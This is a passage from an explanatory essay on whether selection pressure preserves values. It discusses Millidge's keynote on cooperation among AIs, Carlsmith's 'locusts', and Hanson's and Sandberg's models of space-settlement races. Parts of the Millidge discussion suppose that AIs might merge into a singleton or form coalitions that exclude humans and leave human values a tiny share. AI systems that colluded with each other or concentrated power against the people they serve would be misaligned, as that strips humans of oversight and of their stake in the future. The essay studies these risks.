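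Unequal power weakens the case further. A strong player gets 30 by cooperating in all ten rounds. If it always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and x in each of the other nine, so defecting is better for it if 5 + 9x > 30, which means x above roughly 2.8. Between equals x is 1, because the victim retaliates. But if the victim can neither retaliate nor leave, x may be close to 5. Millidge's answer is that being more powerful than any other single player is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. The strongest player still has a reason to cooperate as long as the others can combine against it.

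### Which morals survive selection?

Players in this game can cooperate without moral motives if they can remember past play. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) examines which moral principles selection would preserve if people really held them. In its model, players from a large population meet at random and play games with two possible actions. Each player maximises a material payoff plus a moral bonus for certain outcomes, but only the material payoff counts towards fitness. A principle is stable if the people who hold it do at least as well as any small group of newcomers with other preferences.

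They tested five principles based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations. Care adds a bonus for whatever is best for the other player, and Fairness for the most equal outcome. Loyalty rewards helping those who cooperate and harming those who don't. Sanctity rewards the action that would be best if both players took it, regardless of what the other player does. Authority rewards doing better than the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, every principle except Authority is stable, and in almost every kind of game at least two of the five can persist. This supports Millidge on both cooperation and diversity. But Authority is stable in some other games, so selection can also preserve a desire to be above other people.

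With the payoffs used above, the bonus for cooperating with someone who cooperates must be exactly 2. If it were smaller, two people who shared the principle would defect on each other. If it were larger, they would also cooperate with newcomers who cooperate only most of the time, and the newcomers would do better than them. Avataneo and colleagues say that a society in which meekness overrides everything else will be taken over by people who behave amorally. The same thing happened to the unconditional cooperators in the repeated game.

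All this assumes that players can see each other's morals before they act. There is some evidence that people can, at least roughly. In a 1993 experiment that the paper cites, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma substantially better than those who hadn't. But if players sometimes fail to read each other, and one player's success is independent of the other's, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable preferences. Stable morals can survive there if each player can read the other whenever the other can read them.

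The model also implies that selection need not favour the common good. A principle survives in it because it is not a disadvantage against newcomers, whether or not it makes everyone better off. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* predicts that more market-oriented societies will have more Sanctity and less Care, and reports support for this from a comparison of countries. The Bennett School article likewise criticises market competition for pushing non-monetary values out of decisions.

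### Would digital minds meet the conditions?

Millidge lists conditions under which cooperative values evolve, and doesn't claim that they evolve everywhere. He argues that a society of AIs might fail to meet some of these conditions but meet others better than people do.

| Condition | Why values depend on it | What might change among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system might outgrow all the others combined |
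| Gains from exchange | Without them, cooperation has no point | Systems with a single goal each may have less to trade |
| A risk of cheating | Many norms exist to prevent it | Systems that can read each other's minds might not need the norms |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Reputations might count for more, since AIs may remember better than people do |
| Communication | Large groups need it to cooperate | Cooperation might become easier, since AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
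| Limited computation | Rules save the effort of working out every case | A powerful enough mind could work out every case |

Some of these changes would help cooperation but harm values. If cheating became impossible, AIs might cooperate far better than people do, but they would have little use for honour or honesty. Millidge suggests that this might even be a good thing. Some of his other worries may be exaggerated. He thinks that a system obsessed with paperclips and one obsessed with staplers would have little to trade, but Carlsmith imagines two such agents trading very successfully. Carlsmith worries instead that a market serves whoever has resources, so a thriving trade in paperclips and staples could leave nothing for anyone worth caring about.

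A larger difficulty is that AIs might stop being separate agents. Ancient empires stayed small partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. AIs might also merge, which Millidge compares to the evolution of animals from single cells. He accepts that this could end in a singleton, which nothing would be likely to replace. Very successful cooperation could therefore destroy the equality of power on which his argument depends.

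He hopes that such a "super-mind" would have decent values anyway, because it would have to offer other minds something they could agree with before they joined. A commenter on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego, December 2025* described how minds could merge without finding each other's goals appealing. If a mind that wants staples has 1% of the bargaining power, it can join one that wants paperclips, and the merged mind will care 1% about staples and 99% about paperclips. Both may gain from the deal. Human values would then get a share in proportion to human bargaining power, which might be very small.

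Merging might not end selection either. Millidge expects super-minds to develop something like cancer, in which a part starts to reproduce for its own benefit. The particles inside the cells of Lewontin's mould did the same.

### Cooperation without care

In most of the objections to Millidge, critics accept that AIs might cooperate but dispute whether this cooperation would include the things people want to preserve.

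One reader of Millidge's transcript distinguished between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and being friendly because it is useful. A useful habit can disappear as soon as it stops being useful. For example, the reader had used one kind of appointment calendar for years but switched after hearing about a better one. Someone who cooperates out of habit may take slightly longer to betray an ally than someone who recalculates each time, but neither cares about the ally for the ally's own sake.

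Evolution turned useful behaviour into real affection in humans, and the moral players in the economists' model also value the moral outcome for itself. So competition can favour sincere care, particularly when others can see who is sincere. It is less clear that competition would favour it among minds that could calculate better. Genes could not encode when a friend would be useful to each person, so evolution produced creatures that simply liked their friends. Millidge himself says that a mind that could always work out the best moment to defect would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean, even if that moment never came. His critic argues that this would not take great intelligence, because ordinary people revise thousands of habits whenever circumstances change.

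Kindness to the weak is even harder to explain as a competitive strategy. In the repeated game, cooperation benefits a player because the partner can give something back or withhold it. Farm animals can do neither, and another reader observed that human treatment of other species is not an encouraging precedent. Humans may one day be in the same position. AIs could build trust and coalitions with each other and leave humans out. The members of these coalitions might also be unable to enjoy them. The reader who raised this possibility compared the coalitions to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would have no life in it.

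Others doubt that evolution would repeat itself so closely. Another tool-using species might have evolved social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Each drive that Millidge lists solves a general problem, but a general problem can have many solutions, and people may value only a few of them. Millidge also cites liberalism, which he thinks helped its adherents outcompete most other societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carlsmith suspects that a century or so is far too short to show which possible political system is most competitive.

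Millidge also argues that relief from competition is no safer, because creatures with resources to spare tend to drift at random and most random changes are for the worse. A critic agreed, but thought competition was no more reliable and that no natural force systematically produces goodness. The reply, apparently Millidge's own, largely accepts this. It says competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but future cooperation need not include humans or lead to values we would recognise as good. This is a much weaker claim than the keynote sometimes suggests, and probably the one the evidence supports.

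### How bleak would a world of locusts be?

Even if the pessimists are right about who wins, it still matters how bad the winners' world would be. Carlsmith considers a future in which selection constantly favours agents that value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. He calls them "locusts", though he now regrets comparing them to pests.

Carlsmith thinks the locusts may be more impressive than the usual picture of something like "grey goo", a single mindless replicator that covers everything. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, often against intelligent rivals, so they would probably be extremely clever and keep learning. Their world might also be full of variety, like an ecosystem, with constantly changing strategies.

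Whether competition would preserve consciousness depends largely on whether every capable mind is conscious, which Carlsmith regards as an open question. Perhaps any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself, and has a basic model of itself and the world, is conscious to some degree. If so, even the harshest competition could not remove consciousness without removing abilities that agents need to compete. But if consciousness depends on some particular feature of human brains, more efficient minds might not be conscious.

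Even if every agent that reflects on itself were conscious, competition might not produce what people value. Conscious locusts could be miserable, and Bostrom's economy of separate modules might contain so few self-reflecting agents that it would be mostly unconscious. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that a superintelligence might start a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached, if that was the most efficient way to consume the galaxy. Carlsmith doubted that a blight would do well against clever opponents, but he didn't rule it out.

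Carlsmith is less hopeful about the other things people value. Pleasure might be tied to getting what one wants, and locusts would want things, but he finds this connection less plausible than the one between consciousness and intelligence. Some people think beauty is simply good function, as in a gazelle, but Carlsmith replies that missiles function very well and aren't especially beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he too notes that people are often not nice to the weak. He worries more generally that two things can occur together for a long time and still stop doing so when something optimises hard for only one of them.

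Locusts might also have goods of their own that no human has thought of. Carlsmith gives this little weight, since any particular good thing is unlikely to appear by accident. He compares the locusts' world to wild nature, which some people love and others find appalling, and adds that the locusts' world would still have wars. He thinks it might be tolerable, but that the chance of it being terrible is high enough that nobody should let competition run and hope for the best.

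## Which settlers end up at the frontier of an expanding civilisation?

Agents similar to Carlsmith's locusts win a race to settle space in a much older economic model. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of colonist would live at the frontier, the leading edge of a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. He concluded that the colonists who advanced fastest would eventually occupy it, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

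Hanson was writing about the search for intelligent life elsewhere, where some astronomers had used selection to argue the opposite. Michael Papagiannis thought the distances between stars would limit growth, so only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they could settle much of the galaxy. Both arguments concern which civilisations last long enough to send many people out. Hanson's model starts later, with selection among the colonies, so even a peaceful civilisation might in time have a very different frontier.

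### Oases and seeds

In the model, space is a desert with a few oases, such as stars, where useful resources are concentrated. A seed is anything that can cross the desert and start a colony. It lands at an oasis, the colony grows, and the colony then launches seeds of its own. Four quantities describe this cycle:

- R(s) is the amount of resources that a colony can spend on seeds after s years at its oasis.
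- C is the cost of launching one more seed, so a colony can launch R/C of them.
- A is mortality, meaning the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive a journey of x light-years.
- G is growth, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey, so that G = R/(CA).

The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, where v is the seed's speed in flight. C and A also depend on v and on a seed's "hardness", its ability to survive collisions with dust and cosmic rays.

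Hanson's conclusion rests mainly on three assumptions. The first is that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. The second is that colonists have varied or changeable values and are independent enough to act on them. The third is that settlement lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to get well ahead of the rest. The model also holds technology fixed, because Hanson thinks settlers will eventually know the laws of physics well and have explored most of the useful designs.

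### The frontier rule

Suppose each colony at the frontier had two surviving seeds on average, so that G = 2. The colonies would be multiplying, but not moving as fast as they could. One of them could launch its seeds slightly earlier, or send them slightly farther, and still expect more than one to survive. If its descendants kept doing this, they would get ahead of everyone else, grow in number, and become the new frontier.

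The same thing can happen again whenever G is above 1. It stops when any further gain in speed would push G below 1, because a line that leaves fewer than one successor per colony dies out. The colonists who remain at the frontier must therefore be following the strategy that solves this problem:

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Here x/T is the average speed of advance, including the years spent at oases. At the maximum, G equals 1, so on average one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

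The fastest colonists dominate the frontier because everyone slower has fallen behind, not because they leave the most successors. Their fitness is rather low, since colonies behind the frontier grow in number from one generation to the next and so leave more than one successor each on average.

### An illustration

The following illustration uses invented numbers, not Hanson's. After s years a colony can launch (s/10)³ seeds. They fly at half the speed of light (0.5c) and die at a rate of 0.1 per light-year, so about a tenth of the survivors die in each light-year and A = e^(0.1x).

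Setting G = 1 gives the greatest distance that a colony can send its seeds without its line dying out:

(s/10)³ = e^(0.1x), so x = 30 ln(s/10).

A journey of x light-years takes 2x years, so the frontier advances at x/(s + 2x). This speed is highest when s/x is lowest, which happens when ln(s/10) = 1, or s = 10e ≈ 27.2 years. The colony then launches e³ ≈ 20 seeds, which travel 30 light-years. One generation takes 27.2 + 60 = 87.2 years, and the frontier advances at 30/87.2 = 0.344c.

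A colony that launched after 20 years could send only 8 seeds and would have to aim at stars 21 light-years away. One that waited 40 years could send 64 seeds 42 light-years. Both would advance at 0.338c. At 27 years, waiting another year would let the colony send 11% more seeds 1.1 light-years farther, but would add 3.2 years of waiting and flying. The extra distance divided by the extra time is 0.344 light-years per year, which equals the colony's average speed at that point, so waiting no longer helps.

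Suppose one group of colonists uses half its resources for other things, such as art or comfort. It then needs 34 years to produce the same 20 seeds, and advances at 30/94.2 = 0.318c. When the leaders have gone 10,000 light-years, which takes about 29,000 years, this group is 750 light-years behind.

Bostrom's premise that sacrificing valued things helps agents to compete is easier to defend at the frontier, because a colony expands more slowly if it uses any resources for something other than speed. But colonists need not lose everything people value, since some of it takes few resources. A group that used 1% of its resources for art would fall only about 10 light-years behind over a distance of 10,000 light-years.

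### How frontier colonists would behave

Colonies would benefit greatly from harder seeds. If the death rate per light-year is constant, doubling the seeds' hardness reduces the number needed to the square root of the original number. In the illustration, 20 seeds become about 4.5, so the colony could spend up to 4.5 times as many resources on each. The savings grow with the number of seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds would be worth a million that were twice as hard, or a thousand that were twice as hard again.

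Frontier colonists would also not discount any return that kept up with the wave of settlement, however long it took. Far from its origin, the wave should keep a constant shape and move outwards at a constant speed. The value of a landing then depends only on where it falls relative to the wave, so a landing at the frontier in a million years is worth as much as one at the frontier today. Colonists would be in a great hurry about everything else. In the illustration, a landing at a given star loses about 11% of its value for each year of delay. Hanson suggests that colonists might therefore leave most starlight uncollected, because the return from building collectors would come too late.

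The settlers who end up at the frontier may leave home late. If the death rate is constant, a colony should keep its resources at home until their growth rate begins to fall. Hanson infers that settlers who followed frontier strategies would start leaving the solar system in earnest only once economic growth here had begun to slow.

Some oases would stay empty for good, because a seed becomes less likely to find a free oasis as a region fills up. Suppose that no oasis could ever produce more than 1,000 seeds. Once a seed's chance of finding a free oasis fell below one in 1,000, a colony would expect fewer than one successful landing, even if every seed survived the trip. Colonists would then stop sending seeds. They would also ignore oases where growth was too slow, and Hanson suggests on this basis that a wave of alien colonists might have passed the Earth and left it untouched.

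Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson described the colonists' lives for general readers. He called them "rapacious" because they would use up each oasis without caring what happened to it after they left, and "hardscrapple" because they would have almost no luxuries. He thought they could still find happiness and nobility. He did not try to predict their art or languages, or whether each seed would carry one mind or the plans for trillions. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

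### The colonists left behind

Most of the settled universe will eventually be far behind the frontier, so who lives there matters more than who lives at the frontier. Colonists fall behind through bad luck, such as a late launch or a slow flight. The 1998 paper assumes that these colonists keep the preferences of their frontier ancestors, and works out how they would behave in a crowded region. Each generation stays longer at its oasis than the last. Colonists accept poorer kinds of oasis and spend more on finding out which ones are free. If they can't make their seeds harder, they send more of them at lower speeds. On average, they fall further behind the frontier.

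The 2008 essay adds that they would come to take gambles. A colony in the middle of the pack gains little from travelling at an average speed, so it would accept a chance of going much slower in return for a chance of going much faster. Some colonies might live off others as parasites or predators. Groups of related colonies might cooperate along a shared path outwards, keeping strangers out and aiming for different stars.

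If they all cared only about catching up, they would eventually abandon the regions far behind the frontier. Hanson compares the result to the aftermath of a wildfire, which burns the kindling to ash but leaves the thick trunks standing. But he points out that a few colonists could change this outcome completely by giving up the race and staying at some oases, which they could develop before resettling the deserted ones nearby. He expects this to happen. Selection at the frontier works against groups that leave people behind, but only weakly, as with the group that spent 1% on art.

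The colonists who stay behind would then own the interior. Hanson assumes that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so the first colonists to settle an oasis properly can keep it indefinitely. Suppose that 99% of frontier colonists leave a permanent group at one oasis in 1,000, while the other 1% leave one at every second oasis. The 1% will found about 83% of the permanent colonies. If all these colonies then spread equally fast, those founded by the 1% will hold most of the region behind the frontier.

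Hanson calls the strategies of those who stay "somewhat arbitrary", because the race has not selected for them. This greatly weakens the model as a forecast of most of the future. It predicts a thin shell of colonists who use everything for speed, but almost nothing about the values of those who settle inside the shell. Hanson acknowledges that some selection might act on them later, but he does not model it.

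### Cane toads in Australia

Nobody can yet test the model in space, but biologists have watched a frontier change the animals that live on it. In 1935, cane toads, which are native to South America, were brought from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests on farms. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, report that the toads' north-western front advanced by less than 15 km a year at first and later by more than 50 km a year. Their data come from 650 radio-tracked toads in 44 studies. As the toads crossed tropical Australia, the distance they typically travelled each day rose from 20 metres to 200. Toads in South America and Hawai'i moved much less than those at the Australian front.

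The difference seems to be at least partly genetic. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the offspring of toads from the front inherit their parents' rapid dispersal.

The best-known evidence is the toads' leg length. Researchers waited for the toads about 40 miles east of Darwin, and Live Science (2006) reported that the first arrivals had legs up to 6% longer than average, with shorter-legged toads following. Later measurements showed a more complicated pattern. *It is lonely at the front* (Hudson, Brown and Shine, 2016) reports that, among 3,094 wild toads in Hawai'i and Australia, legs were shortest relative to body length in places that toads had occupied for 11 to 20 years. They were longer both at the front and in the oldest populations. Females had their longest legs at the front, but males had theirs in the long-established populations.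 *Locomotor performance in an invasive species* (Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, 2010) reports that toads from the front had more endurance but were no faster over a short distance. The tracking data are therefore better evidence of frontier selection than leg length is.

Some of this may strictly be "spatial sorting" rather than natural selection, a distinction Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) draw in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. If toads differ in how far they travel, only the best travellers will be at the front, and they will have to breed with each other. Some of their young will inherit speed from one parent and stamina from the other, and will travel farther than either. The biologists compare this to a race between rowing boats that stops now and then so that neighbouring boats can swap crew. The leading boats swap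 with one another and end up with more and more of the strong rowers.

Fast toads don't need to have more surviving young to become common at the front. In a computer model where the tendency to disperse had no effect on the number of offspring, it still became common there within 100 generations. Fast toads may even do worse, since they suffer more spinal injuries and die at a higher rate. Hanson's frontier works in much the same way, since the colonists at the front are the fastest ones rather than those with the most successors.

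The toads also show how quickly frontier traits can disappear once the frontier has moved on. *Cane toad pioneers speed up invasions*, a 2013 summary of research by Tom Lindström and colleagues, reports that toads at the front travelled more than twice as far in a year as toads tracked at the same site a few years later. In *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, Kelehear and Shine (2020) dissected more than 1,200 toads from a site near Darwin, starting three years after the species arrived. Over the next three years, the females' legs became shorter for their size, and the males developed more of the rough skin and yellow colouring that go with breeding. Kelehear and Shine could not tell whether the change was genetic or a response to more crowded conditions.

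This resembles Hanson's colonists giving up the race, but the mechanism is different. Kelehear and Shine found no toad that stayed at the site for more than a year, so newcomers could quickly replace the pioneers. Colonists with a strong defensive advantage could hold an oasis for ever, so their frontier habits might last much longer. Toads also inherit their tendencies through genes and combine them by mating, whereas colonists might deliberately change theirs after arriving. Toads mature in about a year, so they have had roughly 80 generations in Australia. In the illustration, 80 generations of colonies would take 7,000 years.

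Even among toads, a moving frontier did not always produce faster travellers. The southern front in Australia never accelerated and still moves at less than 10 km a year, which Shine and colleagues attribute to cooler weather. In Hawai'i, where suitable land was limited and patchy, the toads did not evolve to travel farther. Frontier selection seems to require a large and fairly uniform region. Space may not be uniform enough, and Hanson himself expects colonists to slow down at the edge of the galaxy, where oases become scarce.

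### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model fails if somebody can enforce claims to empty oases, because colonists would then have no reason to race for them. Hanson thinks enforcement would be very hard at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the illustration supports him. A patrol ship that left from one hop behind the frontier at 0.5c would have to fly 96 light-years to catch up, and only about one in 15,000 such ships would survive. If it stopped to refuel and build replacements, it could advance no faster than the frontier itself. But enforcers could travel with the first settlers, or the settlers could be built to obey rules wherever they went, and the argument is much less convincing against these possibilities than against a police force that starts late.

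The assumption of varied values can fail in a similar way. Hanson imagines a strong central government that gives all colonists nearly the same personality for a million years and has each one prevent its neighbours and descendants from changing. If they all wanted slow settlement, they would settle slowly. He thinks the decisive period for imposing common rules begins when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and richer expeditions can overtake any group that breaks away. Once growth slows, the chance to impose such rules may soon be gone.

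For selection to act on settlers' values, those values must vary and colonies must resemble their founders. Experiments with beetles show the effect of inheritance. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* compared populations that spread normally with populations in which the beetles' positions were shuffled, so that the offspring of the fastest did not stay at the front. After ten generations the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average, but the variance in speed between them was 41 times as large, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Even where traits are inherited, then, a forecast of the average frontier may be a poor guide to any particular one. A second experiment, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, found that populations at the edge had evolved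 lower growth rates, possibly because dispersal used energy that would otherwise have gone into offspring.

Selection takes longer when colonists sacrifice less. In the illustration, colonists who devote half their resources to things other than expansion are one hop of 30 light-years behind after the leaders have gone 400 light-years. Those who devote 1% don't fall that far behind until the leaders have gone about 29,000 light-years, more than a quarter of the way across the galaxy. Selection at a frontier within one galaxy might therefore eliminate ideals that take a large share of resources and leave those that take little almost untouched.

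If technology keeps improving, the first settlers to leave may not stay in front. Suppose engineers at home can build seeds that are twice as hard for the same price a thousand years after the first wave leaves. A second wave would advance at 0.408c and overtake the first after about 2,200 light-years, if the first had left enough oases for it to use. Hanson's frontier rule would then apply only after progress had largely stopped.

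The prediction that latecomers get only leftovers also depends on neighbouring colonies gaining little from working together. Hanson admits that economies of scale have helped people far behind the frontier compete very well in recent human history, and that he has assumed such economies away. If large groups of colonies were much more productive than single ones, the interior might become more powerful than the frontier. If attack took fewer resources than defence, the first people to settle the interior might lose it to conquerors. Neither change would by itself stop the fastest colonists from reaching new oases first.

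Some of the detailed results are less robust than the rule. If the frontier is an expanding sphere instead of a flat front, slightly more than one seed per colony has to survive, because there is more space to fill ahead. The square-root rule for hardness requires a constant death rate. But the 1998 paper points out that, with a constant death rate, colonists behind the frontier would always do better to fly on than to land among competitors. If all of them did so, none would ever land, so the illustration is reliable only at the very edge.

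Hanson also allows for slower waves of people who want the resources that the first wave ignored. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the volume of the first if it moved at under 79% of the first wave's speed. The colonists who spend half their resources on other things move at 92.5% of the leaders' speed, so they could cover about four-fifths of the leaders' volume. Whether it matters that they would arrive second everywhere depends on what the leaders have left behind.

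Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that long journeys require many stops. The 2008 essay states that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. In the illustration, the best length for a hop is 3 divided by the death rate. If seeds died at 0.0001 per light-year instead of 0.1, the best hop would be 30,000 light-years, and colonists could cross the galaxy in three or four hops. Selection would then have few generations to act on, and the time spent at each oasis would hardly affect the speed of advance. Colonists who spent half their resources on other things would be only about one light-year behind after 10,000 light-years.

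## How much room does the reachable universe leave for selection?

Hanson's fastest settlers take over the frontier because small differences in speed add up over a long race. Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that the race is finite. Because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, a probe that leaves now will never catch the farthest galaxies. The region it could still reach is called the reachable universe. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) puts the edge of this region at about 4.7 billion parsecs (15 billion light-years) at today's distances, for a probe travelling at the speed of light.

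### Racing first and enjoying later

Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they can postpone the happy lives. They would devote as many resources to speed as the Locusts do until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then use their resources for what they value.

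Their probes would have to carry instructions for this last stage. But any such probe already needs an enormous memory for its software, star charts and technical knowledge, so the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to its data. Most of its mass would be engines, fuel and machinery in any case. Shulman therefore suggested that the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

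10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01 light-years,

which a probe near the speed of light covers in less than four days. Accidents along the way, such as meteorite impacts or an awkward gap between stars, would make a much bigger difference.

The figure of one in a trillion is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. At one part in a billion, the gap would still be only 10 light-years. By contrast, the colonists in the earlier illustration who spent 1% of their resources on art lost 10 light-years in every 10,000, which would put them 10 million light-years behind after 10 billion light-years.

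If space went on for ever, even a speed penalty of one in a trillion would eventually let the faster group surround the slower one and take everything beyond it. But if the two civilisations began 10 light-years apart, the faster one, the Locusts, would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain that distance, about 650 times as far as the edge of the reachable universe.

Shulman made a similar point about waste, arguing that settlers have most reason to burn an oasis for speed early on, when their descendants could still claim much empty space. That reason disappears as space fills up, and the Eudaimonians would then stop, since they do not want to burn the last oases. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, only an eighth of the galaxies lie within half the distance to the edge, so a race that consumed all of these would still leave seven-eighths.

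Hanson accepted much of this in the comments. He replied that anyone who controls a large share of the early frontier can control a large share of whatever the race leaves unburned, but that they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else. They must also leave each oasis alone until it is too far behind the frontier to affect the race, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

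A further objection was that somebody has to provide the resources for a payload that brings them no benefit. One answer was that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and few people would support probes that did nothing except copy themselves. Whether the instructions would survive billions of years of copying without mutating is a separate question. Even if they did, racing first would protect only the share of the frontier the Eudaimonians had at the start. Compared with a universe they had to themselves, which was the comparison Shulman used, an even split without waste would be about half as good.

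### Direct launches to other galaxies

Hanson's frontier has many short hops, and selection can act at each one. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a way to settle the reachable universe with hardly any hops. A civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to launch a self-copying probe directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrives builds copies of itself and sends them to the stars of that galaxy. They consider payloads from 500 tons to less than a millionth of a gram. They estimate that the launches would take about six hours, hence the title, though their most pessimistic estimate is eleven thousand years.

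This leaves two generations between the home system and the last star. Suppose one type of probe starts as 1% of the total and leaves 1% more successors per generation than its rivals. After two generations, its share would be 1.02%. To reach half, it would have to leave ten times as many successors as its rivals in both generations. Sandberg draws the same contrast with Hanson's model.

Some settlers might add stops to save energy or to extend the range of slower probes. According to *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, a summary on LessWrong, aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Stops extend range because a coasting probe slows relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half the speed of light (0.5c) reaches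 1.24 billion parsecs, while one that stops to relaunch every billion years reaches 2.31 billion. At 0.8c the gain is 60%, and for probes travelling very close to the speed of light it is small.

He suggests that stops might be about 100 million parsecs apart, roughly the width of the great voids between galaxies. A line of probes would then make about 47 hops to reach the edge of the reachable universe. With one generation per hop, a 1% advantage would raise a type from 1% of the population to 1.6%, while a 10% advantage would raise it to 47%. Under these assumptions, the reachable universe is large enough for selection to matter only when advantages are big.

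Direct launches might also lose out to probes that gather material and copy themselves on the way. An inert probe needs a second round of launches after it arrives to cross its target galaxy, which takes about 100,000 years if the galaxy is as wide as ours. Self-copying probes could arrive all over the galaxy at once, and might take most of it even if they left home 10,000 years later. But they would have to bring whatever they gathered up to their own speed, which takes a great deal of energy, and nobody has shown that the scheme would work. If it did, many generations could pass in flight, and selection would again have time to act.

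### What speed costs in mass

*Space races* asks how fast settlers could go if they cared about nothing else. They have a mass R, and can turn any of it into energy with perfect efficiency. They make a fraction f of it into probes and use the rest to accelerate them. Relativity gives a moving object γ times the energy it has at rest, where γ is 1 for an object standing still and grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. The energy before and after launch must be equal, so

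Rc² = γ × fRc², which gives γ = 1/f.

Since γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²).

Settlers who want more speed must therefore launch fewer probes, or lighter ones. The table shows this trade-off for a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Share of mass made into probes | Speed | Years behind a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.436c | 1.3 billion |
| 50% | 0.866c | 155 million |
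| 10% | 0.995c | 5 million |
| 1% | 0.99995c | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9999995c | 500 |

Near the speed of light, cutting a probe's mass to a tenth for the same energy cuts its delay behind light to about a hundredth. Settlers soon have very little time left to gain, however much energy they use.

Reaching every galaxy within range takes less energy than the table might suggest, because the nearer targets don't need fast probes. Sandberg considers a plan in which every probe arrives at the same moment, so that speed is proportional to distance. He calculates that the farthest probes can approach the speed of light if f is about 0.27. That figure looks too low. If the targets fill a sphere evenly, the average γ of the probes is 3π/4, or about 2.36, and the energy balance requires f to be the reciprocal of this, about 0.42. On either figure, a substantial part of the mass can go into the probes.

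Real probes would also have to stop. Even an ideal rocket must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to brake from 0.87c, and 19.9 times to brake from 0.995c. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket braking from 0.87c would need to start with about 64,000 times the mass of its payload. Dust grains can destroy a fast probe, and at 0.94c interstellar hydrogen would deliver about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of its front. These hazards probably set a practical speed limit, beyond which extra fuel would not help.

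Settling the reachable universe would use few resources compared with those it would make available. On Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes at 0.96c to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources.

### Who wins a race between rivals?

If two groups from the same planet race each other and each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as the other group and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

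A small advantage in mass can be enough to arrive first. Suppose that both groups build the same number of identical probes, and that the poorer group uses half its mass to build them. If the other group has 1% more mass, its probes travel at 0.869c instead of 0.866c. Over a billion light-years, they arrive 3.8 million years earlier.

A group that kept back 1% of its mass for other purposes during the race could lose every contested galaxy to a rival that kept back nothing. Shulman's settlers avoid this by keeping back almost nothing until the race is over, an example of what later writers call strategy-stealing. But the same calculation shows that values need not decide the race, because a group of Eudaimonians with slightly more resources would beat the Locusts everywhere.

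The poorer group can compete by aiming at fewer targets and sending faster probes to each. The richer group can match this if it finds out, so secrecy and surprise matter. Once both sides reach the practical speed limit, more fuel gives no advantage, and a launch becomes a gamble that the other side's probe will fail on the way. Sandberg thinks this could lead groups to launch large numbers of unreliable probes, like buying lottery tickets.

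A group that starts poor may also get rich on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and then pools their resources to travel to the target, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must spend more than 7 but less than 40 years gathering resources. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars first.

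Launching early is not always an advantage either. If waiting d years raises a probe's speed from v1 to v2, the later probe arrives first over a distance L when

L/v1 − L/v2 > d.

Over a billion light-years, making a probe that travels close to the speed of light one part in a billion faster saves about a year, enough to justify launching it a year later. Groups whose technology is still improving should therefore delay launching, possibly until nothing important is left to invent. By then the richest group can expect to win, so a poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, on the EA Forum, makes a related argument about rival nations. It argues that Earth's entire economy could not compete with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of energy collectors around the Sun, so whoever owned the swarm would control the long-term future.

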